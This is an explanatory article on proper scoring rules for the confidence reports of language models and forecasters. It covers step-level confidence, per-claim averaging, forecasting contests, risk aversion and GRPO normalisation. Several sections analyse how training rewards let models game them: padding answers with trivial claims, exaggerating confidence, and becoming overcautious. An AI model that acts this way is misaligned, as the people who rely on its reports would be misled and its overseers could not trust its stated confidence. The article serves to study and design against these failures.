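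One way to merge the reports is to multiply them. This makes sense if the steps succeed or fail independently and the final answer is right exactly when every step is. Ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%. If such solutions are right about 11% of the time, the merged number is well calibrated, even if far fewer than 80% of the steps are correct and the step reports are therefore overconfident.

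Wu and colleagues also tried taking the lowest report. To arrive at 11% under this rule, the model must report 11% for at least one step. The other reports can be anything higher, because only the lowest affects the reward.

Under a strictly proper score, a truthful merged number has the highest expected reward, but all sets of reports that merge to that number earn the same reward, so the score doesn't determine the individual reports. Suppose a solution has two steps and its final answer has a 0.49 probability of being right. If the merged number is the product, the two reports could be 0.7 and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.98, or 0.49 and 1. If it is the minimum, one report must be 0.49 and the other can be anywhere from 0.49 to 1.

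Truthful step reports can even lower the reward. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80% chance of being right, but the steps are either all right or all wrong, so the whole solution also has an 80% chance of being right. Under the product rule, truthful reports give the solution a confidence of only 11%, and the model does better by reporting about 97.8% for every step. Wu and colleagues found that wrong solutions often contain several errors, and they observed overconfident steps under the product rule. Taking the minimum instead overstates confidence when errors are independent. The lowest truthful report is then 80%, but the final answer has only an 11% chance of being right, so the model gains by understating its confidence in one step.

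### Product and minimum compared

Wu and colleagues compare the two rules using a measure they call SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) gain. At each threshold t, a program shows only the responses with a confidence of at least t. Averaging over all thresholds gives the shares of all responses that are shown and right and that are shown and wrong. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the right share to the wrong share, minus the logarithm of the same ratio when the program shows everything.

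A response with confidence r appears at a fraction r of the thresholds, so the gain simplifies to the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in right responses to average confidence in wrong ones. A gain of 0 means the two averages are equal. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.806 means right responses have 2.2 times the average confidence of wrong ones.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME. Wu and colleagues scored each step by giving GPT-5 the correct final answer and asking it to judge the step.

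| Confidence reports | Gain, whole response | Squared error, whole response | Gain, steps | Squared error, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.084 | 0.599 | 0.027 | 0.419 |
| Trained on one report per response | 0.802 | **0.161** | – | – |
| Trained on the product of step reports | **0.806** | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.305 |
| Trained on the lowest step report | 0.683 | 0.194 | **0.301** | **0.251** |

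For the whole response, the product did about as well as a single report and better than the minimum, but the minimum did better for the steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to assign low confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. The reward doesn't require this, since a model could get just as much reward by always assigning low confidence to the last step instead. The model may have assigned low confidence sensibly because it also had to explain its doubts.

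The step reports are still weak as probabilities. GPT-5 judged 53.7% of the steps from the model trained on the minimum to be right. If that model had reported 53.7% for every step, its squared error would have been 0.249, slightly better than the 0.251 it achieved. The gain also exaggerates the lead over larger models. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a gain of only 0.019 for its steps, but it ranked a right step above a wrong one in 72% of pairs, compared with 74% for the model trained on the product and 79% for the one trained on the minimum. A model whose confidences are all close to 1 has a low gain even if it ranks its steps fairly well.

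The PPO critic did about as well as stated confidence on whole responses, but it didn't work for individual steps. Its prediction drops when a solution runs into a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

### Scoring each sentence and averaging

The sentences of a fixed text are like a fixed set of questions, so an average of strictly proper scores keeps truthful reports best.

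*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Rewarding Doubt*, applied this to descriptions of chest X-rays. The medical model MedGemma-4B wrote its findings and added a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A language model judged whether the reference report supported each sentence, and the reward was the mean clipped log score over all sentences. As in *Rewarding Doubt*, the reward acted only on the confidences.

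Training on 1,500 examples reduced the calibration error per sentence from 0.438 to 0.239. The share of pairs in which a supported sentence had the higher confidence rose from 56% to 63%, and the quality of the findings barely changed. The model remained overconfident. The reference reports supported 42% of all its sentences, 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8, and 64% of the 53 sentences with a confidence of 10. Keeping only those 53 sentences removed most of the content and lowered the quality score for the findings from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead of deleting them.

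In an earlier experiment, training also changed the text, not just the confidence reports. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write a paragraph about a given subject, such as a person or a college, with a confidence report after each sentence. A frozen copy of the model compared each sentence with web pages and graded its accuracy from 0 to 10. The main part of the reward was again an average of log scores, but with the grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1, in place of a yes-or-no outcome. The log score still rewards truthful reports, because its expected value is highest when the reported confidence equals the expected rescaled grade.

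They compared this with a model that had learned from examples with suitable confidences. On test subjects from the same dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge, the reward lowered the squared error from 0.089 to 0.060 and the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.082. On biographies, which the training did not include, the calibration error fell from 0.261 to 0.111.

Other scores also worked, but less well than the log score. The squared error was 0.073 with a quadratic reward and 0.082 with a linear one. Zhang and colleagues say the log score did better because it is proper. This may explain why it beat the linear reward, but the quadratic reward is proper too. The log score more likely beat the quadratic reward because it penalizes confident mistakes more steeply.

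Their code departs slightly from a proper score. It rescales each sentence's log score and raises its absolute value to the power of 1.5, to make the scores of good and bad reports differ more. If a sentence is either true or false, and has a 0.7 probability of being true, the best report is then about 0.716. The model can choose only multiples of 0.1, so its best report is still 0.7.

### Why an average rewards padding

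The theorem about averages requires that the reports don't change the set of questions. In a long answer, the model writes the questions itself, because each claim it makes becomes a question to score.

If each claim earns the reward 2ry − r², a truthful report has an expected reward of p², so a claim with p = 0.5 earns 0.25. If the model adds a trivial claim that is certain to be true, such as "Paris is a city", that claim earns 1 and the average across claims rises to 0.625. Leaving out the uncertain claim raises the average to 1. Every report is still truthful, but the answer has become less useful.

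Adding the scores up instead of averaging them changes what the model should write. The table shows expected rewards for truthful reports:

| Claims in the response | Average of 2ry − r² | Sum of 2ry − r² | Sum of penalties −(r − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| One with p = 0.5 and a certain trivial one | 0.625 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| One with p = 0.5 and a guess with p = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.34 |
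| Only the certain trivial one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | – | 0 | 0 |

Summing rewards encourages the model to make more claims, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.01 on average. With summed penalties, a claim that has probability p of being right adds an average penalty of p(1 − p), so the model does best by writing nothing or only what is certain. Merging the reports by taking their product or minimum avoids both problems, because an extra step with a confidence of 1 leaves the result unchanged.

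A designer who sums the rewards can subtract a fixed penalty for each claim. With a penalty of 0.36, a claim is worth making only if p² exceeds 0.36, so p must be above 0.6. This discourages wild guesses, but a trivial truth still earns 0.64. To prevent padding with trivial truths, the program also has to check whether the claims answer the user's question.

### What happened in training

The reward in LoVeC favours sentences that are obviously true or obviously false, and a small bonus for accuracy hardly changes this. Under the formula in the code, a certainly true sentence earns 33.1, and a certainly false one earns 31.6 if the model gives it a confidence of 0. If the model is 70% sure of a sentence that is either true or false, and truthfully reports 0.7, it earns 28.6 on average. A model that fully optimised this reward would therefore choose even a blatant falsehood over an informative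 claim it is 70% sure of.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour and found none. Responses averaged 131 words after training with the reward, compared with 132 for the model trained on examples, and the accuracy of the text was 0.73 for both. Measures of variety in meaning and vocabulary also changed little, and a reading of 100 responses showed no systematic repetition. If the model had replaced informative sentences with trivial ones, the length might not have changed, but accuracy should have risen. The parts of the reward for informativeness and format may have helped prevent this. The training also made only one pass through the data, and longer training might still lead the model to exploit the incentive.

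*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) includes safeguards against padding. The model lists its planned claims, each with a confidence, and a separate program checks them against web sources. In the stage that trains for accuracy, a true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6. This is the earlier threshold bet with t = 0.6, applied to each claim and summed. The whole response gets −1 if another model judges that it doesn't address the question or that its claims can't be checked. Liu and Wang warn that without a relevance check, the model may earn reward for true but irrelevant statements.

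They also varied the deduction per claim. A deduction of 0.6 gave the best combination of accuracy and coverage of the relevant facts. With a deduction of 1, a true claim earns nothing and a false one loses a full point, and the trained model became cautious and left out more of the facts. This is direct evidence that a reward can teach a model to say less. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a different safeguard against overly short responses, adding terms for detail and relevance to a factuality reward.

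When Liu and Wang trained accuracy and confidence together by adding 1 − (r − y)² to the reward for each claim, the model became overconfident, and about 95% of its confidence reports ended up above 0.9. The penalty of 0.6 per claim also lost its effect. A claim with a truthful report now gets 0.4 + p² on average, so even a claim that is certain to be false gets 0.4, and only the checks on relevance and format discourage extra claims. Liu and Wang give two other reasons for the overconfidence. True claims became so common during training that high confidence was usually rewarded, and the rewards of different responses depended much more on which claims they contained than on how well the confidences matched whether the claims were true.

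They addressed this by training the confidences on a fixed set of claims. Another language model corrected the confidences in a response and left the claims unchanged. They then trained the model to prefer the corrected version using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes one of two given responses more likely relative to the other. Because both versions contain the same claims, this stage gives the model no incentive to choose easier ones. In the later accuracy stage, they applied the reward only to the words of the claims, not to the confidences.

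On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false claims, the full procedure ranked a true claim above a false one in 67% of pairs, compared with 62% for the best version of joint training. The improvement was mainly in ranking, since the procedure's squared error of 0.195 was within joint training's range of 0.181 to 0.198. The DPO stage on its own had raised the squared error from 0.200 to 0.214. DPO compares pairs of responses and doesn't use a scoring rule, so the theorems about truthful reports don't apply to it. Zhang and colleagues still got good results from a similar method, with a squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.060 for their log-score reward.

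### Scoring what a reader learns from the text

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score the forecasts a reader makes after reading the text instead of scoring the claims in it. They took questions with known answers from TriviaQA and turned each into a broader request for a paragraph on the topic. The model, Llama 2 7B, received only the request. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

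Human readers would have been too slow for training, so Band and colleagues replaced them with two language models. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other estimated how probable the paragraph made each answer. Llama also needed some ability to express doubt before this training. The researchers therefore sampled many paragraphs for each request and had another model summarise them, with confidences based on how often each claim appeared. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

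This design removes the incentive to pad the response with trivial claims, because the questions come from the dataset and the model can't replace them with easier ones. A trivial sentence increases the reward only if it helps the reader answer, and leaving out a useful but uncertain claim makes the reader's forecast worse. However, the reward depends only on the reader's answers to these questions, so it gives no direct incentive for accuracy in the rest of the paragraph.

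Readers of the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only for correctness, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. This was true of human readers on TriviaQA and simulated readers on science questions. The model also expressed useful degrees of confidence when writing biographies, a task it was not trained on.

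A model can also look accurate by making vague claims, which are easier to get right. In the biographies, even before the reward training, the model that had learned from summaries made a higher share of true claims than the one trained for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this to its less precise claims. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the fully trained model was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland but certain that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. Scoring each claim would reward such vagueness, even though it doesn't help a reader who has to say where Byrne was born.

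The log score rewards the model most when the reader's forecast matches the model's confidence, but the numbers in the text may not match it. If readers treat a stated 90% as 75%, a model that is 75% sure scores highest by writing 90%.

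## Prizes, caps and risk aversion applied to the total score

Adding up proper scores keeps reports truthful only if the forecaster wants to maximize her expected total. A contest rewards her for beating everyone else, and an exam may stop counting points at full marks. A cautious person may care more about avoiding a bad total than reaching an excellent one. In each case an extra point is worth more at some totals than at others, so the value she places on the total is a non-linear function of it. Her best report on one question can then depend on the other questions and on her rivals, and it often differs from the true probability.

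### When only the winner gets a prize

Suppose a forecaster believes that a team has a 70% chance of winning, and she knows that her only rival has reported 70%. The prize goes to the forecaster with the lower squared error, with a coin toss for ties. If she also reports 70%, she wins the prize half the time. If she reports 71%, she wins it whenever the team wins, which she expects 70% of the time. A report of 100% would do equally well, because the size of her lead doesn't matter.

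Honest reporting can reduce a forecaster's chance of winning even more when the two forecasters disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes 80% and the other reports 90%. If the first reports truthfully, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance by her own estimate. Reporting anything above 90% raises her chance of winning to 80%.

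If she doesn't know the rival's report, she has a reason to report complete certainty. Suppose the rival is equally likely to report any number between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome. A report of r then wins with probability r if the answer is yes and 1 − r if it is no, so her overall chance of winning is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). This is the linear payoff that encourages exaggeration, so the contest has made a strictly proper score improper.

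With many rivals, she can also improve her chance of winning by reporting differently from them. If nine rivals all report 100%, joining them gives her a 10% chance, since all ten tie whatever the answer is. If she reports 99%, she loses when the answer is yes but wins alone when it is no, which gives her a 30% chance.

Over many questions, extreme reports make the total more variable, and a contest rewards that. Take 20 independent questions that each have a true probability of 0.7, and suppose that winning a large contest requires a total squared error below 2.8. Truthful reports have an expected total of 4.2, and they reach the target only if at least 18 answers are yes, which has a probability of 3.5%. Reporting 0.9 on every question raises the expected total to 5.0, which is worse, but doubles its standard deviation from 0.82 to 1.64. Now 17 yes answers are enough, and the chance of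 winning triples to 10.7%. (In a real contest the target would move, since the rivals' totals depend on the same outcomes.)

A forecaster who is ahead has the opposite incentive. If she can see her closest rival's remaining reports, she can copy them to keep her lead.

Prizes that rise faster than the score, such as Metaculus's, which are based on the squared score, have a milder effect of the same kind. The expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance, so if two forecasters have the same positive expected total, the one whose total varies more has the larger expected square.

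At least one contest winner has described doing this deliberately. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the games of an American college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote an interview with Andrew Landgraf, who created the winning model in 2017. He estimated each team's chance of winning each game, modelled what his competitors would submit, and then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish. A capable forecaster spent effort on modelling his rivals that he could have spent on predicting the games. This is only one winner's account, so we can't tell from it how common the strategy is or how much it helped him.

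Exaggerated reports aren't always worse for the organiser. In one model of what forecasters know, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of truthful ones, a result Witkowski and colleagues attribute to Lichtendahl and co-authors (2013). But an organiser with truthful reports can use better methods than a simple average, such as pushing the average away from 50%.

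### A contest that keeps reports truthful

No contest that picks its winner without randomness can make truthful reporting strictly best. On a single yes-or-no question, once the rivals have reported, a given report wins always, never, only if the answer is yes, or only if it is no. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some must win in exactly the same cases, which makes them equally good for the forecaster. With more questions, there are more possible sets of winning cases, but still finitely many.

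Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF). For one question and n forecasters, it works as follows:

1. Score every report with a strictly proper rule that stays between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − y)².
2. Give each forecaster a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters from her own, divide the difference by n, and add it to her chance.
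4. Draw the winner with these chances.

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so no chance is negative, and the adjustments cancel out, so the chances add up to 1. With three forecasters, the result looks like this:

| Report | Score if yes | Chance of the prize if yes | Score if no | Chance of the prize if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 38.8% | 0.36 | 22.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 32.8% | 0.64 | 36.2% |
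| 0.5 | 0.75 | 28.3% | 0.75 | 41.7% |

If the answer is yes, for example, the forecaster who reported 0.8 scores 0.96 and the other two average 0.795. A third of the difference is 0.055, which raises her chance from 33.3% to 38.8%.

She can't change her rivals' scores, so her expected chance of winning is a constant plus 1/n times her own expected score, and reporting truthfully maximises both. In the first example, where her belief is 70% and her one rival reports 70%, she now wins 50% of the time if she tells the truth and 45.5% if she claims certainty.

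The subtraction in step 3 is essential. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would also give chances that add up to 1, but that sum can depend on whether the answer is yes or no, so a forecaster may gain by misreporting. Witkowski and colleagues consider a forecaster who believes 50% and faces a rival who reports 100%. If scores are divided this way, she wins with probability 0.71 if she reports 50% and 0.74 if she reports 80%.

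Multiplying a forecaster's score by a factor that depends on other people's reports also gives her a reason to misreport, even though she can't influence those reports. If her rivals have evidence of their own, they tend to report higher numbers when the answer will be yes, so the factor gives the two outcomes unequal weight. In a worked example with four forecasters, one who believes 80% does best by reporting 84%. ELF avoids this because its lottery uses her rivals' reports only to set an amount that it subtracts.

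When there are several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them, which is equivalent to drawing one question at random and holding the lottery for that question. Truthful reports are still strictly best even if the questions are correlated.

### What the lottery costs

ELF always gives the most accurate forecaster the highest chance of the prize, but with n forecasters this chance can't exceed 2/n. With 100 forecasters, the limit is 2%, and the realistic chance is lower. If the best forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.15 and everyone else has 0.20, she wins with probability 1.05%, compared with 1% in a random draw. An organiser who wants to hire the best forecaster would learn little from the result.

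For one question and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues consider truthful contests that treat forecasters alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always favour the more accurate one. They prove that none of these contests picks the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF with a suitably scaled score. They also prove that no truthful contest with these properties can rank forecasters by the log score, because the log score has no lower bound.

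A second version, called I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It does better when there are many independent questions, because the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

This approach can take many questions to identify the better forecaster. If two forecasters have expected squared errors of 0.15 and 0.20, the better one wins each lottery with probability 52.5%. She has about a 69% chance of taking the prize after 100 questions, and needs roughly 1,100 questions for a 95% chance. In the contest with 100 forecasters, she would need more than 200,000 questions to be 95% sure of winning more lotteries than one particular rival.

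I-ELF also needs a stronger condition for truthfulness. The outcome and the reports on one question must give a forecaster no information about the other questions. The prize again depends non-linearly on a total, here the number of lotteries won. When the questions are independent, a better chance of winning any one lottery always improves her chance of the prize, so she can treat each question separately. When they are correlated, winning a particular lottery may matter more for the prize if the answer to that question is yes than if it is no, and she would shift her report accordingly.

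### Caps and floors on the total

Suppose two independent questions each have a true probability of 0.7, and each report earns 1 − (r − y)². The table shows the expected total for someone who gives the same report on both questions. In the third column the total can't rise above 1.6, and in the fourth it can't fall below 1.4.

| Report on both questions | No limits | Cap at 1.6 | Floor at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
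| 0.55 | 1.535 | **1.535** | 1.535 |
| 0.70 | **1.580** | 1.472 | 1.614 |
| 0.90 | 1.500 | 1.314 | 1.684 |
| 1.00 | 1.400 | 1.204 | **1.694** |

Without a cap or floor, a truthful forecaster scores 1.82 if both answers are yes. The cap lowers that score by 0.22 but doesn't raise her score when the answers are no, so she does better with cautious reports that rarely reach the cap, and best with about 55% on each question. The floor instead limits the loss from confident mistakes, so claiming certainty on both questions scores better than telling the truth.

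A designer may still want to limit the total score. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, the follow-up to the work on exams that score only the surest answer, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study how a teacher can get students to work on several tasks when the grade must stay within a fixed range. Averaging over many questions keeps the grade within the range but makes each question worth very little. Students have a stronger reason to study for each question if the teacher makes each one count for more and cuts off the rare totals that fall outside the range.

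Hartline and colleagues warn that cutting off the total can break truthfulness in general, and then construct a rule that avoids this. It relies on these conditions:

- Each question is equally likely to have either answer, and the questions are independent.
- After studying, a student either knows an answer or has no idea, so her belief is always 0, 1/2 or 1.
- A student who says "I don't know" throughout gets exactly half of the maximum grade.

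For example, suppose everyone starts with 50 points out of 100, gains 10 for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses points for "I don't know". A student who knows four answers has 90 points. If she guesses on two more questions, she ends with 100, 90 or 70 points, since the cap turns 110 into 100. Guessing lowers her average total from 90 to 87.5.

Guessing is as likely to raise the total by a given amount as to lower it by that amount. An honest student's total is never below the middle of the range, so the cap removes at least as much of her possible gain as the floor removes of her possible loss. This depends on the starting point. If everyone started with 20 points, a student who knew nothing could guess on four questions and average 21.25, because the floor at 0 would cancel part of her losses.

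This rule can't produce graded confidence reports. A student who is 70% sure gains 4 points on average by claiming to know the answer, so she has no reason to admit her doubt. The simplest safe design for reports anywhere between 0 and 1 is to scale the scores so that the total never reaches a limit.

### Risk-averse forecasters

People often prefer a certain payment to a gamble with a somewhat higher average. Economists describe this with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit of money adds less value than the one before. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. The analyst earns 100 × (1 − (r − y)²), where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. A truthful report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds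 and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this distortion occurs under any smooth, strictly proper score that treats yes and no alike. A risk-averse forecaster's best report lies between 50% and her true probability, and it moves closer to 50% as she becomes more risk-averse. Her best report equals her true probability only when that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

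They give an exact formula for the log score. Suppose the forecaster earns b times the log score and has the utility function −e^(−αz), where z is money and α measures her risk aversion. She then reports her true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). If αb = 1, this is the square root, so someone who believes 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, reports odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%. Cutting the payment to a tenth raises her report to 88%. But the size of the payment makes no difference for another common family of utility functions, in which risk aversion depends on proportional changes in wealth.

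Risk aversion makes laboratory data harder to interpret. Palfrey and Wang found in 2009 that people's predictions of other players' moves seemed better calibrated under proper scores than under a linear one. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that the subjects may instead have been badly overconfident, and that risk aversion may have pulled their reports back towards 50%. They also point out that someone with logarithmic utility reports truthfully under a linear payoff, because their utility from a payment r is log r, which is the log score.

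### Hedging across related questions

With the exponential utility function above, a risk-averse forecaster treats independent questions separately. If αb = 1 and her belief is 70% on each question, she reports 60% on each. But if two questions are certain to have the same answer, their scores rise and fall together, so she reports 57% on both, as she would on a single question with twice the stakes. With ten such questions, she reports 52% on each.

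If some of a risk-averse forecaster's reports are already fixed, she can use a new question to hedge against them. Suppose she has reported 90% and can't change it. New evidence then lowers her belief to 70%, and she faces a second question about the same event. A risk-neutral forecaster would report 70%. With αb = 1, the risk-averse forecaster does best by reporting 34%, because a "no" would lose her a lot on the first question and a low report on the second would offset part of that loss. Hedging can therefore move a report to the opposite side of 50% from her belief, which risk aversion on a single question never does.

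### Correcting the payments or paying in lottery tickets

If the designer knows the forecaster's utility function, she can choose payments whose utilities form a proper score. Liu and Saona describe all the payment rules that work for the utility function −e^(−θs), where s is the payment and θ the degree of risk aversion. In Savage's theorem, truthful payments come from the tangent lines of a convex curve. Here the designer draws a positive concave curve G instead and reads off the height of its tangent at r, measured at 1 if the outcome is yes and at 0 if it is no. With g(r) as the slope of that tangent, the payment is

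s(r, y) = −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(y − r)].

The expression in square brackets equals e^(−θs), and the forecaster wants to minimize its average. Each tangent lies on or above the concave curve and touches it at r, so at a belief of p the tangent for r = p is the lowest.

For example, the curve G(r) = 1 + r(1 − r) gives the payment −(1/θ) ln[1 + (r − y)²]. Someone with θ = 1 who believes 70% reports 70% under this rule, but about 64% under the ordinary Brier reward. The correction works only if θ matches the person's risk aversion, and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller note that measurements of individual risk aversion are noisy and can shift with mood.

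No fixed payment rule can recover exact probabilities from people with unknown risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove that if a rule is truthful for every risk-aversion parameter θ, then for reports strictly between 0 and 1 it either ignores the report or pays one amount when the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a smaller amount otherwise. The second kind of rule reveals only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 50%. It is truthful for everyone who prefers more money because, with only two possible payments, they all want the best chance of the larger one.

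The classic remedy extends this idea by making the score the chance of winning a fixed prize. With a prize of £100 and the score 1 − (r − y)², a report of 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the answer is yes and a 51% chance if it is no. Someone who believes 70% has an overall chance of 79% if she reports truthfully and 75% if she reports 50%. She should prefer 79% however risk-averse she is. ELF is robust to risk aversion for the same reason. The score has to be bounded, so the designer can use the log score only if she restricts the permitted reports.

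Paying in lottery tickets has worked less reliably in laboratories than the theory suggests. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller describe the evidence as mixed, citing experiments from the 1990s. The theory assumes that people prefer a higher chance of the prize and can see which report provides it. Either assumption may fail in practice, so this method may not produce truthful reports.

### When a trained model faces these incentives

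Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward and doesn't penalise variance, so a strictly proper reward doesn't push a model's reports towards 50% the way a cash payment pushes a cautious person's. Using a lottery to determine the model's reward would only add noise. Suppose the true probability and the report r are both 0.7. Replacing the score 1 − (r − y)² with a reward that is 1 with probability equal to the score, and 0 otherwise, would leave the expected reward unchanged and raise the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.41.

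If the designer transforms the reward, training maximises the expected value of the transformed reward, so the transformation acts as the model's utility function. Flattening high totals makes the model risk-averse and favours cautious reports, while stretching them favours extreme ones. Zhang and colleagues raised their log scores to the power of 1.5, which stretches high scores and so slightly encourages exaggeration.

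Limits on rewards can do more damage. Suppose a designer avoids infinite penalties by treating every log score below −2 as −2. A wrong answer then scores −2 at both 87% and 100% confidence, while a right answer still scores higher at 100%. The model does best by claiming certainty whenever its true probability is above about 69%. Limiting the reports instead avoids this. If the program treats reports above 86.5% as 86.5% and reports below 13.5% as 13.5%, the penalty still stops at −2, but claiming certainty scores the same as reporting 86.5%, and no report does better on average than the truthful one.

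A model is in a contest when its reward depends on coming first, for instance when only the best of several sampled responses is rewarded. Developers can also create a contest without changing the reward, by training many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best on a small test. No version has an incentive to exaggerate during training, but the selection favours versions whose extreme reports happened to be right. In the example with 20 questions, a version that always reports 90% is three times as likely to reach the target as one that truthfully reports 70%.

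## Group normalisation in reinforcement learning

A training algorithm first turns rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response did than a baseline. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, calculates advantages in a way that can favour exaggerated confidence even if the reward is strictly proper. The problem is most severe when all the responses GRPO compares are forecasts of the same event.

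### How GRPO calculates advantages

GRPO avoids the cost of training a critic, the network that predicts rewards in PPO, by comparing several responses to the same prompt:

1. Sample G responses.
2. Calculate the reward Rᵢ of each response.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation σ, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

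The advantage of response i is therefore

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (σ + ε).

The division keeps updates at a similar size whether the rewards in a group differ by a lot or a little.

Now suppose that the prompt asks whether it will rain tomorrow, and that the true probability is 0.7. Four responses report 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. They share one outcome, since it will either rain or stay dry. Under the Brier reward, the group's standard deviation is 0.043 if it rains and 0.099 if it stays dry. The advantages are:

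| Report | Advantage if it rains | Advantage if it stays dry | Expected advantage | Expected advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.52 | 1.36 | −0.66 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.005** |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | −1.46 | **0.46** | −0.005 |

When the chance of rain is 70%, the truthful report of 0.7 has the highest expected advantage if the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean reward. If it also divides by the group's standard deviation, a report of 0.8 does much better than 0.7. Rewards vary more within the group on dry days, so the division reduces the penalty for overconfidence on those days more than it reduces the gain from high confidence on rainy days.

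### Why the division favours certainty

For a general result, suppose the reports cluster tightly around a value r, with standard deviation s, and one report is above the group's average by a small amount d. If the outcome is yes, that report's Brier reward is about 2(1 − r)d above the mean reward, and the standard deviation of the rewards, σ₁, is about 2(1 − r)s. If the outcome is no, its reward is about 2rd below the mean, and the standard deviation, σ₀, is about 2rs.

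Without the division, the expected advantage is

p · 2(1 − r)d − (1 − p) · 2rd = 2(p − r)d.

This is positive while r is below p and negative once r is above it, so training pushes the reports towards the true probability. With the division, the factors 2(1 − r) and 2r cancel, and the expected advantage becomes

p · d/s − (1 − p) · d/s = (2p − 1)d/s.

The current report r no longer affects which way training moves the reports. If p is above one half, higher reports always have higher expected advantages, so the reports move towards 1. If p is below one half, they move towards 0. The linear payoff 1 − |r − y| creates the same incentive, since its expected value also has a slope of 2p − 1. The log score has the same problem, because its slopes, 1/r for a yes and 1/(1 − r) for a no, cancel in the same way.

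*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derives a more general approximation for large groups. GRPO's expected advantage has the same two terms as the true one, but GRPO divides the yes term by σ₁ and the no term by σ₀. When reports are tightly clustered, σ₀/σ₁ is r/(1 − r), so at r = 0.9 a no outcome has only a ninth of the weight of a yes outcome.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. Their Proposition 2 covers large groups in which every response has the same evidence. It shows that each update pushes the reports towards a tilted target instead of the true probabilities. To find this target, we divide each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation that the rewards would have if that outcome occurred, plus ε, and rescale the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question with tightly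 clustered reports, the target is approximately

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

With a true probability of 0.7, the two results agree on the direction of the push:

| Reports clustered around | Push without the division, 2(p − r) | Push with the division, 2p − 1 | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

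The two pushes are in different units, so only their signs can be compared. The target is always higher than the current reports and rises with them, so the reports can't settle at 0.7. The distortion fades only if the rewards become so similar that ε is large compared with σ.

With three or more outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that it can also flatten the reported probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another. It sharpens the probabilities if the more likely outcomes also have the smaller standard deviations.

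### Spread-out reports and small groups

If the reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal by symmetry, so the division doesn't favour either outcome in a large group. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 reports with a true probability of 0.7. GRPO's advantages closely matched the true ones when the reports were spread evenly. When they were concentrated around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of overconfident reports, and the error was larger when they were concentrated near 1. Training may therefore move scattered reports towards the true probability at first and then past it.

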